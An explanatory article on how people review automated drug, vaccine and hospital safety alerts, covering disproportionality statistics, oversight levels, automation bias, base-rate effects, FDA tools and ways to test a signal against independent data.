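# Human review of AI-generated safety alerts in medicine

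## Automated safety alerts and the people who review them

Medicines, vaccines, operations and hospital stays sometimes harm patients, and health services use software to look for that harm. A safety alert is any automated output indicating that harm to patients may have happened, may be happening or may be about to happen. Some alerts point to real harm, while others are artefacts of the data or the method, caused for instance by a duplicate report or a wrong diagnosis code. Human reviewers have to tell them apart, and how they do so depends on whether the software searches a database of reports, a completed hospital record or the measurements of a current hospital patient.

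### Statistical signals across many reports

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines and vaccines. Much of it relies on individual case safety reports, each of which describes a suspected adverse reaction in one patient in a structured format. Health professionals, patients and manufacturers submit these reports, which are stored in large databases such as VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global collection, and FAERS, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs. There are too many reports for people to compare by reading them all, so drug-safety organisations use software to count them.

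The software usually measures disproportionality, meaning whether an event appears with one medicine more often than the event's share of all reports would predict. Suppose 1% of all reports in a database mention liver injury. A medicine with 500 reports should have about 5 that mention it. If it has 25, the software adds the pairing of that medicine with liver injury to a list for review, usually with a score.

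Drug-safety staff often call such a pair a statistical signal. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a Geneva body whose working groups write guidance on drug safety, uses "signal" more strictly. In the glossary of its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a signal is information that someone has judged likely enough to justify further checking, though it is not yet proof.

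A drug-safety physician or scientist at a regulator or a company makes that judgement, and generally has weeks or months for the whole investigation. The reviewer first compares the drug-event pair with what else is known about the medicine and the disease, including other possible causes of the event. Pairs that pass this check are ranked by priority, then evaluated through a closer reading of the case reports, a search of trial data and the literature, and sometimes a new study. The organisation closes the signal if the evidence refutes it, and keeps monitoring it if the evidence remains unclear.

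A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a pair leaves later patients exposed to a risk without warning. CIOMS considers late detection of a very serious signal in a widely used medicine to be very rare but potentially dramatic for public health. Wrongly accepting a pair uses up scarce expert time and may help attach a needless warning to a useful medicine.

### Flags on past events in one patient's record

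Hospitals also search patients' records after treatment has ended, or at least after the part in question. For example, a simple program can flag every record that contains naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioid painkillers, because a dose given on a surgical ward may mean that the patient had received too much morphine. Other programs use laboratory results, diagnosis codes or the text of the notes. Each flag identifies one patient, one date and a possible event.

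A trained chart reviewer, often a nurse, then reads the record to find out what happened around that date. The patient's breathing may have slowed after a morphine injection, which is harm from treatment. Or the patient may have taken heroin at home and received naloxone on arrival, in which case the flag was correct about the drug but the hospital did not cause the event. An infection specialist reviews suspected hospital infections in the same way, since bacteria in a blood sample can come from the patient's blood or from the skin around the needle.

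The reviewer may spend only a few minutes on a record, but the review is not urgent. It can happen days or weeks after the event, when the record shows the whole course of the illness. The decision rarely changes that patient's treatment, but it does change the hospital's count of harm and what managers do about it. A dangerous practice can continue unnoticed if reviewers reject true events. Accepting false ones makes staff work on a problem that does not exist and makes the hospital look worse than others that reviewed more strictly.

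### Warnings about a patient under care

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days, and early treatment matters. Many hospitals therefore run software that checks a patient's heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood results as staff record them, and displays a risk score or message when the combination looks dangerous.

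The bedside nurse usually gets the sepsis warning first, examines the patient and calls a doctor, who decides whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. Pharmacists and prescribing doctors get similar warnings when an order combines two medicines that interact or sets a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. They all have only minutes to respond, and other patients to care for. If they ignore a correct sepsis warning, the patient can lose an organ or die. Acting on a false one leads to unnecessary tests and antibiotics and takes time away from other patients.

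There is also less evidence than in a chart review. The harm may not have happened yet, so the nurse cannot look up whether the warning was right. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell, because early antibiotics may have prevented the illness the software predicted.

Such tools can also target adverse drug reactions. CIOMS mentions software, some still in testing, for diagnosing them early in the clinic. One tool checks electrocardiograms for signs of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin, and another checks for retinal damage from hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and rheumatic disease.

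### Rules, trained models and language models

"AI" covers very different methods here. CIOMS defines it broadly enough to include programs in which experts wrote every step. The naloxone search is a rule of this kind. Disproportionality is a statistical calculation that researchers conceived in the 1970s and drug-safety organisations began to use in the late 1990s. Organisations combine it with rules for choosing which pairs experts should look at.

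A program creates a trained model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit past examples, such as hospital records of patients who did and did not develop sepsis, so nobody writes the rule by hand. In drug safety, some organisations have routinely used trained models since at least the 2010s to find duplicates, which are separate reports of one event in one patient. CIOMS finds that rule-based duplicate searches are more common and easier to set up, but perform less well.

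Trained models include large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text. Generative ones can also write text, and they may answer the same question differently on different days. A reviewer can check a rule by reading it, but can't check a large trained model that way. Language models add the risk that a wrong answer will be fluent and convincing.

The working group behind the CIOMS report compiled a list of systems in routine use that their owners have described publicly:

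| Task | What the software does | Where it is in routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Coding of medicines | Matches the name a reporter wrote to a standard dictionary | VigiBase |
| Duplicate detection | Finds several reports of the same event in the same patient | FAERS, VigiBase |
| Triage of reports | Sorts individual reports for human attention | Swedish Medical Products Agency, pharmaceutical companies |
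| Triage for signal detection | Selects medicine–event pairs for review | Regulators, international organisations, companies |
| Predictive models for signal detection | Rank pairs by several features of the reports | VigiBase, the Dutch centre Lareb |
| Cluster analysis | Groups reports that describe similar events | VigiBase |
| Literature surveillance | Searches publications for safety data | EudraVigilance (the European Union's database), Lareb |

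Most of these tools prepare or sort material for experts. The CIOMS list is incomplete, since companies often buy their software from vendors who publish nothing about it. It does not cover hospital systems and names no large language models. The working group describes early uses of generative models in drug safety, including summarizing case narratives, searching the literature and drafting follow-up letters to reporters.

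Research has gone further than routine use. *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 papers from 2015 to 2025, covering methods from early word representations to large language models. Sixteen papers were about predicting harm, nearly always before a medicine reaches the market, and 33 were about detecting it afterwards. In the detection papers, the models mostly turn free text into data that can be counted. They pick out the names of medicines and events in a doctor's note, an incident report or a post on a patient forum, work out whether the text links the medicine to the event, and convert the wording into a standard medical term. A mistake at any of these steps carries into the statistics and may look like a real excess of reports. Schreier and colleagues also found that few teams had tested their models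 on data from elsewhere, and they give this as one reason for slow adoption.

### How people measure an alert system

Four terms recur in studies of all these systems.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events that the system flags. If 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis and the software warned about 70 of them, its sensitivity is 70%. Computer scientists call this recall.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-events that the system leaves unflagged: of the patients who never developed sepsis, how many caused no warning.
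- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged items that are real events. It tells the nurse how likely a warning is to be right. Computer scientists call it precision.
- **The reference standard** is the judgement that a study treats as correct when it scores the system or the reviewer, usually the judgement of one or more experts.

People easily confuse sensitivity, the share of real cases a system flags, with positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. A system can flag nearly every real case and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alert, especially when the event is rare. Raising sensitivity also tends to lower positive predictive value, because a hospital that lowers the score at which a warning appears will catch more cases but get more false alarms. CIOMS advises setting that threshold by the relative consequences of each kind of error. Accuracy,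 the share of all outputs that are correct, is a poor guide because a program that never raises an alert is 99% accurate if 99% of patients never develop the condition.

Experts who check every alert learn the system's positive predictive value as they go, but not its sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, someone must also search the items the system did not flag, which takes much longer and turns up little when events are rare.

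All the figures depend on the expert judgments used as the reference standard, and experts disagree, particularly on whether a medicine caused an event. If the expert is wrong and the software is right, the software is still marked wrong. CIOMS recommends giving the experts written instructions and, where resources allow, having more than one expert review each case. Some cases remain unclear even then. In the report's example, a program that removes patients' names from case reports leaves the letters "AF". These might be a person's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and the surrounding text may not show which.

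### Three levels of human oversight

CIOMS takes its terms for the human role from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, published in 2019.

*Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. A sepsis warning works this way if nothing happens until a nurse or doctor acts on it. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts by itself. People can intervene in its design, and they monitor it while it runs, often by checking samples. *Human-in-command* means that people oversee the whole system and its wider effects, including legal and ethical ones, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

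One system can involve all three. For example, a regulator's managers decide to buy software that finds duplicate reports, and keep the power to switch it off. Specialists help to build the test data and later check samples of the output. If the software only proposes pairs, a staff member confirms each one before the database is changed. How the software should be set depends partly on whether staff confirm every pair or only check samples. CIOMS observes that an organisation may have the software flag more possible duplicates when a person will look at every pair, and only the more likely ones when the software will remove reports by itself before the statistical count.

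The CIOMS working group acknowledges that the boundaries of these human-oversight labels vary from source to source. In its summary, CIOMS describes human-on-the-loop as an arrangement in which the machine returns a result and a human checks it, which could include a person checking every output. The group also treats human involvement as a continuum, which allows for a system that passes only difficult cases to a specialist. It expects a risk assessment from any organisation that leaves people out of a major process.

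Another limit, which matters more for safety alerts, is that even a reviewer who confirms or rejects every alert sees only the cases the software flags. If the software doesn't flag a patient with sepsis, there is no alert to review, and the patient depends on staff noticing the illness on their own.

The CIOMS working group wants experts to stay closely involved in individual cases. On its web page, *Working Group XIV*, it welcomes software that relieves experts of repetitive work and leaves them more time for tasks such as judging causes. It also warns that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people in the loop add.

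### Automation bias and alert fatigue

A human reviewer may still fail to correct the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the system did not flag. For example, a chart reviewer may confirm a flagged infection even though the notes describe a contaminated sample, or a doctor may take the absence of a warning as proof that a feverish patient is safe. CIOMS treats automation bias as overlapping with automation complacency, in which people pay too little attention to the output because other tasks compete for their attention. Excessive trust is a particular danger after a system has done well in testing.

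Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts caused by receiving many unhelpful ones. A pharmacist who has dismissed forty pointless interaction warnings that day may dismiss a correct one without reading it. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people trust the software too much. Both can occur on the same ward, and even in the same person. A nurse may click past most warnings but still rely on the system to warn of serious problems.

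## Why an alert still needs expert judgement

Reviewers take time and make mistakes, so a hospital or regulator needs a reason to have them check an alert before deciding what to do about it. The simplest reason is that the harms these systems are meant to detect are usually rare, so most alerts can be false even when the software's error rates seem low.

### Rare events and false alerts

Suppose a group of hospitals runs a program over 100,000 admissions to find injuries caused by medicines, and 1% of the admissions include one. The program's sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 800 of the 1,000 injuries and misses 200. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 admissions without an injury. Of the 5,750 total flags, about one in seven (13.9%) is real.

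A reviewer then reads every flag, and judges 90% of the real ones and 90% of the false ones correctly.

| | Real events | False flags | Share that are real | Share of all 1,000 events found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 80% |
| After review | 720 | 495 | 59.3% | 72% |

The reviewer removed 4,455 false flags and wrongly dismissed 80 real events. Most of the remaining flags are real events, but the hospitals have found fewer real events than the program did alone. Even a perfect reviewer would leave sensitivity at 80%, because the reviewer never sees the 200 events the program missed.

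The reviewer removes about 56 false flags for every real event removed by mistake. A hospital counting past injuries will probably accept that ratio. On a ward, however, the missed event could be an untreated case of sepsis, so staff may prefer to act on doubtful warnings too.

The share of flags that are real depends on how common the event is. Before the program runs, the odds that an admission includes an event are 1 to 99. A flag is 16 times as likely in an admission with an event (80%) as in one without (5%), so it raises the odds to 16 to 99. The reviewer is 9 times as likely to confirm a real flag (90%) as a false one (10%), so a confirmation raises the odds to 144 to 99, a probability of 59%. If only one admission in 1,000 included an event, 1.6% of all flags and 12.6% of confirmed flags would be real. At one admission in ten, the figures would be 64% and 94%.

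This argument depends on error rates, so better software could weaken it. A program with 72% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would match the combined result on its own. The calculation also overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the program's, when a misleading discharge letter can mislead both. It also assumes that the reviewer checks the last flag as carefully as the first, although 5,750 flags at five minutes each take about 480 hours.

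Niklas Norén heads research at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, the Swedish organisation that maintains VigiBase. In *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, an interview on the podcast Drug Safety Matters, he explains that a simple rule can find almost every duplicate report but also flag a huge number of pairs that are not duplicates. People who check all the pairs may grow numb and miss real duplicates that the software flagged. Norén says that his field has seen this happen, though he gives no figures.

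### Facts that are not in the data

A program can use only the data it receives. One that flags a sudden fall in a patient's haemoglobin may not have access to the surgeon's note that the operation would cause heavy bleeding. Reports of suspected drug reactions have worse gaps. Most people who send them do so voluntarily, and they may leave out the dose, the dates or the patient's other illnesses.

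*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal et al., 2024) describes how FDA safety reviewers work with such reports. Much of the useful detail is in the narrative, where the reporter tells what happened in ordinary sentences. Reviewers combine this detail with knowledge from outside the report: how the medicine acts in the body, how the patient's disease normally develops, and whether the event could have appeared so soon after the dose.

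Experts can draw on medical knowledge that a program that only counts reports does not use, and this knowledge can make even a few reports persuasive. Experts attributed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, to the multiple sclerosis treatment natalizumab after only a few cases. The disease was so rare that coincidence was unlikely, the medicine could plausibly suppress the immune system, and the infectious agent was present. A few reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, can also be persuasive if the reaction begins within minutes or hours of a dose and nothing else explains it.

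However, expertise cannot resolve every uncertainty. Ball and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more knowledge can reduce from uncertainty that comes from chance. A reviewer can reduce the first kind by looking up the pharmacology or asking the reporter for dates. But if nobody knows whether the patient took the medicine before or after the symptoms began, the expert can only guess.

### Other explanations for an excess of reports

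Even complete reports can mislead when something other than the medicine has increased their number. Esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other treatment, is an example. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis by Gastaldon and colleagues of 962 esketamine cases in FAERS from the drug's first year on the market.

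Gastaldon's group calculated reporting odds ratios, which compare the odds that a report on one medicine mentions an event with the odds for other medicines. The ratio was about 24 for suicidal thoughts, 5.75 for completed suicide, and more than 1,600 for dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings.

These numbers don't measure how often esketamine causes the event. The FDA restricts the spray to certified clinics under a safety programme that collects reports of sedation and dissociation, so FAERS receives reports that nobody would have sent about another drug. The patients also have severe depression, which causes suicidal thoughts. Publicity about a new kind of treatment may have led to more reports.

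Analysts can account for some of this in the statistics. When they compared esketamine with venlafaxine, another antidepressant, the signal for suicidal and self-injurious thoughts remained, but those for suicide attempts and completed suicide disappeared. Yet someone had to know enough about depression to see that "all other medicines" was a poor comparison. Omachonu and colleagues treat the results as a hypothesis to investigate and conclude that statistical signals need clinical review whether older methods or AI produced them.

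Even an expert who reads the reports may not be able to tell whether a drug caused the harm. The FDA established that antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thinking and behaviour in young people by pooling 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 patients. The rate was 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo. Reading more individual reports would not have shown this, because untreated depression also causes suicidal thinking and behaviour. In a case like this, the most useful thing a reviewer can do is ask for a different kind of study.

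### Changes after deployment

A program that worked well in testing can become less accurate without anyone altering it. CIOMS warns about this problem, which it calls model drift. Drug-safety data are prone to it because reporting habits vary over time and between organisations. In a hospital, a new laboratory method or a change in how staff record diagnoses could have the same effect.

Reviewers notice a fall in specificity sooner than a fall in sensitivity. If specificity in the hospital example fell from 95% to 90%, the number of flags would rise from 5,750 to 10,700, and the reviewers would soon complain. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% instead, the program would miss twice as many events, but the list would look much the same because it would have only 200 fewer flags, or 5,550 in total.

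Reviewing alerts protects better against a rise in false alerts than against a loss of true ones. CIOMS gives the example of a program that identifies serious case reports and starts to miss some. The organisation can have staff read every report marked "non-serious" until it finds and fixes the cause. When developers change a system, its working group advises reviewers to concentrate on the cases that the change affects.

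### False text that reads well

Unlike a risk score, which is only a number, a language model's wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation. Specialists call such output hallucination, and CIOMS warns that it can deceive the people checking it.

Ball and colleagues suggest that a model summarising the reports behind a possible signal could link the medicine to the event in the usual style of a medical assessment, but without the knowledge of pharmacology and disease needed to justify the link. The summary would then look like careful analysis but be full of errors. They did not test this, but *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, reports that language models have fabricated drug interactions and invented references, and that existing safeguards have not solved the problem.

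Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because there is no sentence to check. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, notes that GPT-4 missed several clinically important drug interactions in simulated cases. It recommends sending every alert to a clinician and never letting the software change a prescription by itself. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its misses are poor evidence of how often a current model would fail.

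*Confident but unsupported* (2026), on language models that assess drug-induced liver injury, explains that a model without retrieval can treat the lack of evidence in front of it as a sign that the medicine is safe. Developers can make a model retrieve documents and base its answer on them, which gives the reviewer sources to examine, but the paper adds that the model can still cite genuine records and claim more than they show. The reviewer therefore has to open the source and check whether it supports the claim, which takes up some of the time the summary saved.

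### Someone to answer for the decision

Regulators can change a medicine's label or take the medicine off the market for safety reasons, and patients and manufacturers may want to know why. At the FDA, reviewers record their reasons for including reports in a case series, the set of similar reports they assess together. If the agency's conclusion is wrong, someone can check those reasons to find the mistake.

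CIOMS lists accountability and better performance among the purposes of human oversight. A named doctor might be less accurate than a program on some task and still be the right person to take responsibility for it. But naming a doctor does not by itself make the output safer, and the responsibility means little if the doctor has ten seconds per alert, cannot see the data behind it, or has no authority to reject it.

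### Two tools at the FDA

The FDA has spent more than a decade trying to automate parts of case review. Ball and colleagues, most of whom work at the agency, report that its safety reviewers accepted a tool that searches for duplicate reports but were unwilling to rely on one that estimates how likely it is that the medicine caused the event.

Reviewers used to look for duplicates by hand in spreadsheets, comparing the structured fields of two reports and then their narratives. The developers built software that compares many of the same details and shows which ones it used. During a six-month study, all safety reviewers could try it on their own cases. Most said they were likely or very likely to use it, and they had medium to high confidence in its output. One reviewer said it had found duplicates they would have missed. Reviewers still checked the proposed pairs, which is fairly easy with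 both reports open.

For the causality tool, three experts rated a set of reports on a five-point scale, and developers then trained software to predict the ratings. Even after the researchers reduced the scale to two groups, all three experts agreed on only 61% of the reports. The software therefore learned from uncertain ratings. It also did not use outside clinical knowledge and relied on some features that human reviewers do not use.

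The developers suggested using the predictions to decide which reports to read first. This would have saved little work, since reviewers still had to judge every report in the series. The developers also offered a version that only identified whether a report had enough information for a judgement. Reviewers worried that this version would discard an important case, and asked to see the components behind the result.

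Ball and colleagues attribute the difference to how well people understand each task. Reviewers could describe how they recognise a duplicate, so they could compare the software's method with their own. But nobody has fully written down how an expert judges cause from a case report, which makes it hard to verify that a program reasons correctly. Ball and colleagues want researchers to record what reviewers do, step by step.

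FDA staff and academic colleagues based this account partly on voluntary feedback, and it measures acceptance more than accuracy. Reviewers might reject a useful tool because it is unfamiliar, or like a poor one because it resembles their own habits. The FDA staff and their colleagues say separately that the programs that predict which reports are useful or point to a cause do not perform well enough to work without expert review. They also note that many simpler jobs, such as checking whether an event is already in the package insert, were still done manually, which made reviewers doubt that software could handle a harder one.

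### The case for less review

The 61% agreement is evidence against the reliability of the experts as well as the software. Ball and colleagues concede that in many situations nobody has measured human performance to show how good the software needs to be. Myeong Gyu Kim and co-authors, who studied language models for the same task, call causality assessment subjective and resource-intensive.

Norén argues that organisations should compare software with people as they work in practice. Reviewers get hungry, bored and distracted, and a short, tidy experiment will miss that. The comparison should also include what happens when nobody does the work. VigiBase holds 42 million reports, too many for any team to search by hand for duplicates. Requiring human review of every possible pair would leave most duplicates in the database.

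While a regulator's staff work through false alerts, patients continue to take a medicine that may be harmful. CIOMS acknowledges that software can create more work than it removes if it needs too much checking. The working group thinks basic tasks, such as coding medicines and events or redacting personal details, may need little human intervention.

More accurate software also makes review less effective in one respect. People are more likely to miss errors when errors are very rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. For example, a reviewer who has approved 500 correct outputs in a row is more likely to miss the next mistake. CIOMS concludes that highly accurate systems may need their own monitoring methods. Experiments on how often reviewers catch wrong outputs are directly relevant to this problem.

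These objections are strong against a rule that a person must approve everything, but weaker against review of difficult judgements. Experts may disagree because a case is uncertain, and a program that returns one confident answer hides that uncertainty without removing it. Human error does not show that the software is better; someone still has to test both on the same cases under working conditions.

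### What decides whether a task needs an expert

The most important factor is whether the task has a right answer that someone can check, as matching a misspelt brand name to a dictionary usually does. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, finds language models more practical for narrow jobs, such as spotting labelling or dispensing errors, than for drug-safety reasoning without supervision, because developers can score the results of the narrow jobs against a clear standard.

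Even a task that looks simple can lack a clear answer. Norén gives the example of deciding whether a report concerns a pregnant patient, which the report may not make clear. Coding an event can be similarly difficult, because two standard terms may both fit the reporter's words. His centre's program for coding medicines can pass difficult cases to a person, so specialists do not have to read the easy ones. This works only if the program correctly identifies the difficult cases.

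Some mistakes are also often more harmful than others. If software deletes a genuine report as a duplicate, the organisation may detect a signal late or never, whereas a missed duplicate wastes some of an assessor's time on a case series that is smaller than it looks. A person should therefore check proposed deletions more closely than pairs the software left alone, at least where the report is important.

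The FDA's proposed approach, which CIOMS summarises, combines two of these considerations: how much the model's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence, and how serious the result would be if the decision were wrong. The risk rises with either. A disproportionality score has limited influence if it only determines which case reports a scientist reads this week. The same score would need much more scrutiny if an organisation used it to close a signal without reading the reports.

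## Testing a signal from drug and vaccine surveillance

A disproportionality score flags a medicine and an event for review but does not explain how the reports came to be in the database. The reviewer first checks that the reports describe separate patients and are coded correctly. The reviewer then reads the cases together, looks for other explanations for the excess of reports, and compares it with data from another source before deciding what to do. In practice, reviewers often return to an earlier step, for example by rereading the case reports after finding an odd result in hospital data.

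### How the software calculates the score

The software sorts every report in the database into one of four groups:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine | a | b | a + b |
| All other medicines | c | d | c + d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of reports on the medicine by its share of reports on everything else:

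PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR), the measure in the esketamine study, uses odds in place of shares:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (a × d) / (b × c)

Suppose a database of a million reports includes 1,000 on one medicine, 20 of which mention liver failure. Of the 999,000 reports on all other medicines, 2,000 mention it. The shares are 2% and about 0.2%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is about 10. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is about 10.2. The two measures stay close as long as the event appears in a small share of the reports in both groups.

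Analysts usually add a 95% confidence interval. For the ROR, they calculate it from the standard error of the ROR's logarithm, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d). In the example, the interval runs from 6.5 to 15.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the formula treats the 20 reports as separate observations and doesn't account for bias.

Ratios are unstable when counts are small. If the expected count for a pair is 0.1 and there is one report, the ratio is 10. The information component, a measure used with VigiBase, adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing, which lowers that ratio to 2.5, and then takes the logarithm to base 2. *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines*, a study of Brazilian children and adolescents, cites earlier work in which the ROR produced more false alerts than the information component but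 missed fewer signals.

Some analysts accept a signal only if several measures agree. *Real-world pharmacovigilance reports of hepatitis A inactivated and hepatitis B (recombinant) vaccine* required agreement among four, and found an excess of endocrine disorders based on 30 reports. On a common scale, the excess was about 6.8 by all four measures. They agree because they are calculated from the same table, so duplicates or wrong codes in it would affect them all.

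### Checking the reports

A doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may each report the same case. Suppose the reviewer of the liver failure signal finds that 15 of the 20 reports are duplicates. Removing them leaves 5 reports among 985, and the PRR falls from 10 to about 2.5. The confidence interval for the ROR now runs from 1.1 to 6.1.

Removing the duplicates makes the signal much weaker but doesn't disprove it. The medicine still has five cases where about two would be expected, which is above the common PRR threshold of 2. The reviewer also has to check whether duplicates were removed from the other medicines' reports, because removing them only from the flagged medicine's reports makes it look safer than it is. If half of the other medicines' 2,000 liver failure reports were duplicates too, removing those would bring the ratio back up to about 5.

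Software finds duplicate reports by comparing details such as the patient's age and sex, the medicine, the dates and the event. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's program vigiMatch does this for VigiBase, according to a narrative review of AI in drug safety by Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025). Two reports can match closely but describe different people. For example, a vaccination clinic may treat dozens of people of the same age on the same day, and two of them may faint. The reviewer looks for details in the narratives that could belong to only one person.

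The European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicate reports in 2025 and created 106,666 merged reports, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). In 2024 it assessed slightly more pairs but created only 52,661 merged reports. The agency attributes part of the rise to a change in how its algorithm weighs the details and part to clearing up small clusters of Canadian duplicates. The number of duplicates an organisation finds therefore depends on its software and priorities as well as on the data.

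EudraVigilance holds 31.3 million reports but only 17.9 million cases, because a reporter can send new information about a patient several times. An analyst who counted each follow-up report as a new patient would give more weight to the cases with the most follow-ups.

Miscoding puts a report in the wrong cell of the table. A clerk may confuse two medicines with similar names, or choose "liver failure" for a patient who only had an abnormal blood test. If 10 of the 20 reports turn out to describe only mild test results, the PRR halves. The reviewer finds such mistakes by comparing the code with the reporter's words and, where possible, with the medical record. The European agency recoded the medicines or substances in 66,150 reports in 2025.

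### Reading the cases together

Once the reports are clean, the reviewer reads them as a series, looking for features that the cases share, such as a similar delay after the dose, an unusual type of patient or a rare form of the illness. Judging whether a medicine caused one patient's event is a separate task with its own methods.

Case reports from Israel and the United States first drew attention to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination. The cases were concentrated in young men, particularly after the second dose. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes how analysts then compared the number of reports with the number expected without vaccination, and how US health records supported the finding.

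The same paper describes reports of heavy uterine bleeding in women of reproductive age who took oral anticoagulants, medicines that prevent blood clots. Clinical trials had included few such women. The FDA examined health records and found that severe bleeding was more frequent in women who took these medicines than in those who did not, and that the risk differed among anticoagulants. The prescribing information now includes the risk.

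A series without a clear pattern is harder to interpret. The cases may be coincidental, or the medicine may be causing a common illness in typical patients, which looks the same as illness that would have occurred without it.

### Other explanations for the excess

Publicity can create an excess of reports without any change in the number of events. Suppose the medicine had only 2 liver failure reports among 1,000, the same proportion as in the rest of the database. After a television programme about the drug, 18 more people report liver failure. The count is now 20 among 1,018, and the PRR rises from 1 to 9.8.

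The reviewer can compare the date each report arrived with the date the illness began. If the 18 reports came within a month of the broadcast but the illnesses were spread over five years, the programme probably explains the rise. The illnesses may still be real reactions that nobody had reported, so the reviewer should not automatically discard late reports. Some groups can also get more attention than others. *Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine* notes that greater awareness makes reports about adolescents and pregnant people more likely.

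**Confounding by indication** means that the illness being treated causes the event, as depression may have done in the esketamine reports. If other medicines for the same illness have 400 liver failure reports among 20,000, their share is also 2%, and comparing the drug with them lowers the ratio from 10 to 1. The reviewer then has to consider whether those medicines might also damage the liver, because the ratio would not reveal a harm common to the whole group. In 2025 the European agency's safety committee assessed possible skin and blood-vessel disorders across a whole group of cancer immunotherapies, and a comparison within the group would be a poor way to detect those.

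**Masking** occurs when another product generates so many reports of an event that a real excess for the medicine under review no longer looks unusual. If a mass vaccination campaign added 100,000 reports to the example database, 10,000 of them mentioning the event, the comparison share would rise from 0.2% to 1.1%. The PRR for the original medicine would drop from 10 to 1.8, although its own 20 cases had not changed.

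Analysts can expose masking by recalculating the ratio without the dominant product. They have to think of doing this themselves, because a ratio below the threshold produces no alert. A joint group of the European agency and member states has assessed the masking effect of COVID-19 reports.

Testing thousands of drug-event or vaccine-event pairs produces some false alerts by chance. *Reported adverse events following monovalent varicella vaccination in children aged 1–12 years* uses data from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts voluntary reports of illness after vaccination. Reports on the chickenpox vaccine contained 3,316 different event terms. If each term had a 5% chance of triggering a false alert, about 166 would trigger one even if the vaccine caused none of the events.

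The researchers' own criteria left 135 signals. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. The correction removed about two dozen signals, including "ear tube insertion", with 10 reports, and "blood lead normal", with 7. A normal lead test is not an injury, and it may be reported more often than expected only because children have the test and the vaccine at the same age. The correction deals with chance but not with that kind of bias. It can also discard a real harm that has few reports, so a reviewer may still read a small series of reports about a serious and unusual illness.

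### Turning to independent data

Voluntary reports don't show how many people took the medicine and stayed well, but health records can. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started in 1990 with several healthcare organisations, links each patient's vaccinations to later diagnoses. Analysts can then compare rates of illnesses between groups, whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine of causing them.

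Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, gives the example of Menactra, a meningitis vaccine licensed in 2005. Soon after the vaccine came into use, VAERS received a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The VSD was already monitoring the vaccine and found no increase in cases. Too few people had been vaccinated to settle the question, and researchers saw the need for a much larger study, but the early result helped officials continue the programme while they waited.

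Health records have errors of their own, and analysts can add more, especially by getting the **background rate** wrong. Suppose a million people receive a vaccine and 12 have a certain illness within 21 days. If the illness affects 100 people per million each year, analysts would expect about 5.8 cases in that time, so the risk seems to have doubled. But if the vaccinated people are older than average and their true background rate is 200 per million, the expected number is 11.5 and the excess almost disappears.

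*Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested this approach on events that the vaccines were not thought to cause, so any alert was false. The approach wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of these events. Adjusting for age and sex reduced false alerts, as did measuring the background rate after a healthcare visit, because people who go to a clinic differ from those who don't. Calibrating the results against the unrelated events brought false alerts down to the intended level, but the method then missed more real effects.

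Background rates also change over time. When Davis and his colleagues tested their system on old data, the older whole-cell whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than the newer acellular one, the opposite of what trials had found. Health plans had been getting better at recording seizures, so more were recorded after the newer vaccine. When the researchers adjusted for this trend, they got the expected result.

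**Repeated testing** is a particular problem for systems that analyze new data every week. If each of 52 independent weekly tests had a 1% chance of a false alert, the chance of at least one in a year would be 41%. Weekly tests of accumulating data overlap, so the true figure is lower, though still well above 1%. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains the usual remedy, in which analysts set the total chance of a false alert in advance and allocate part of it to each test.

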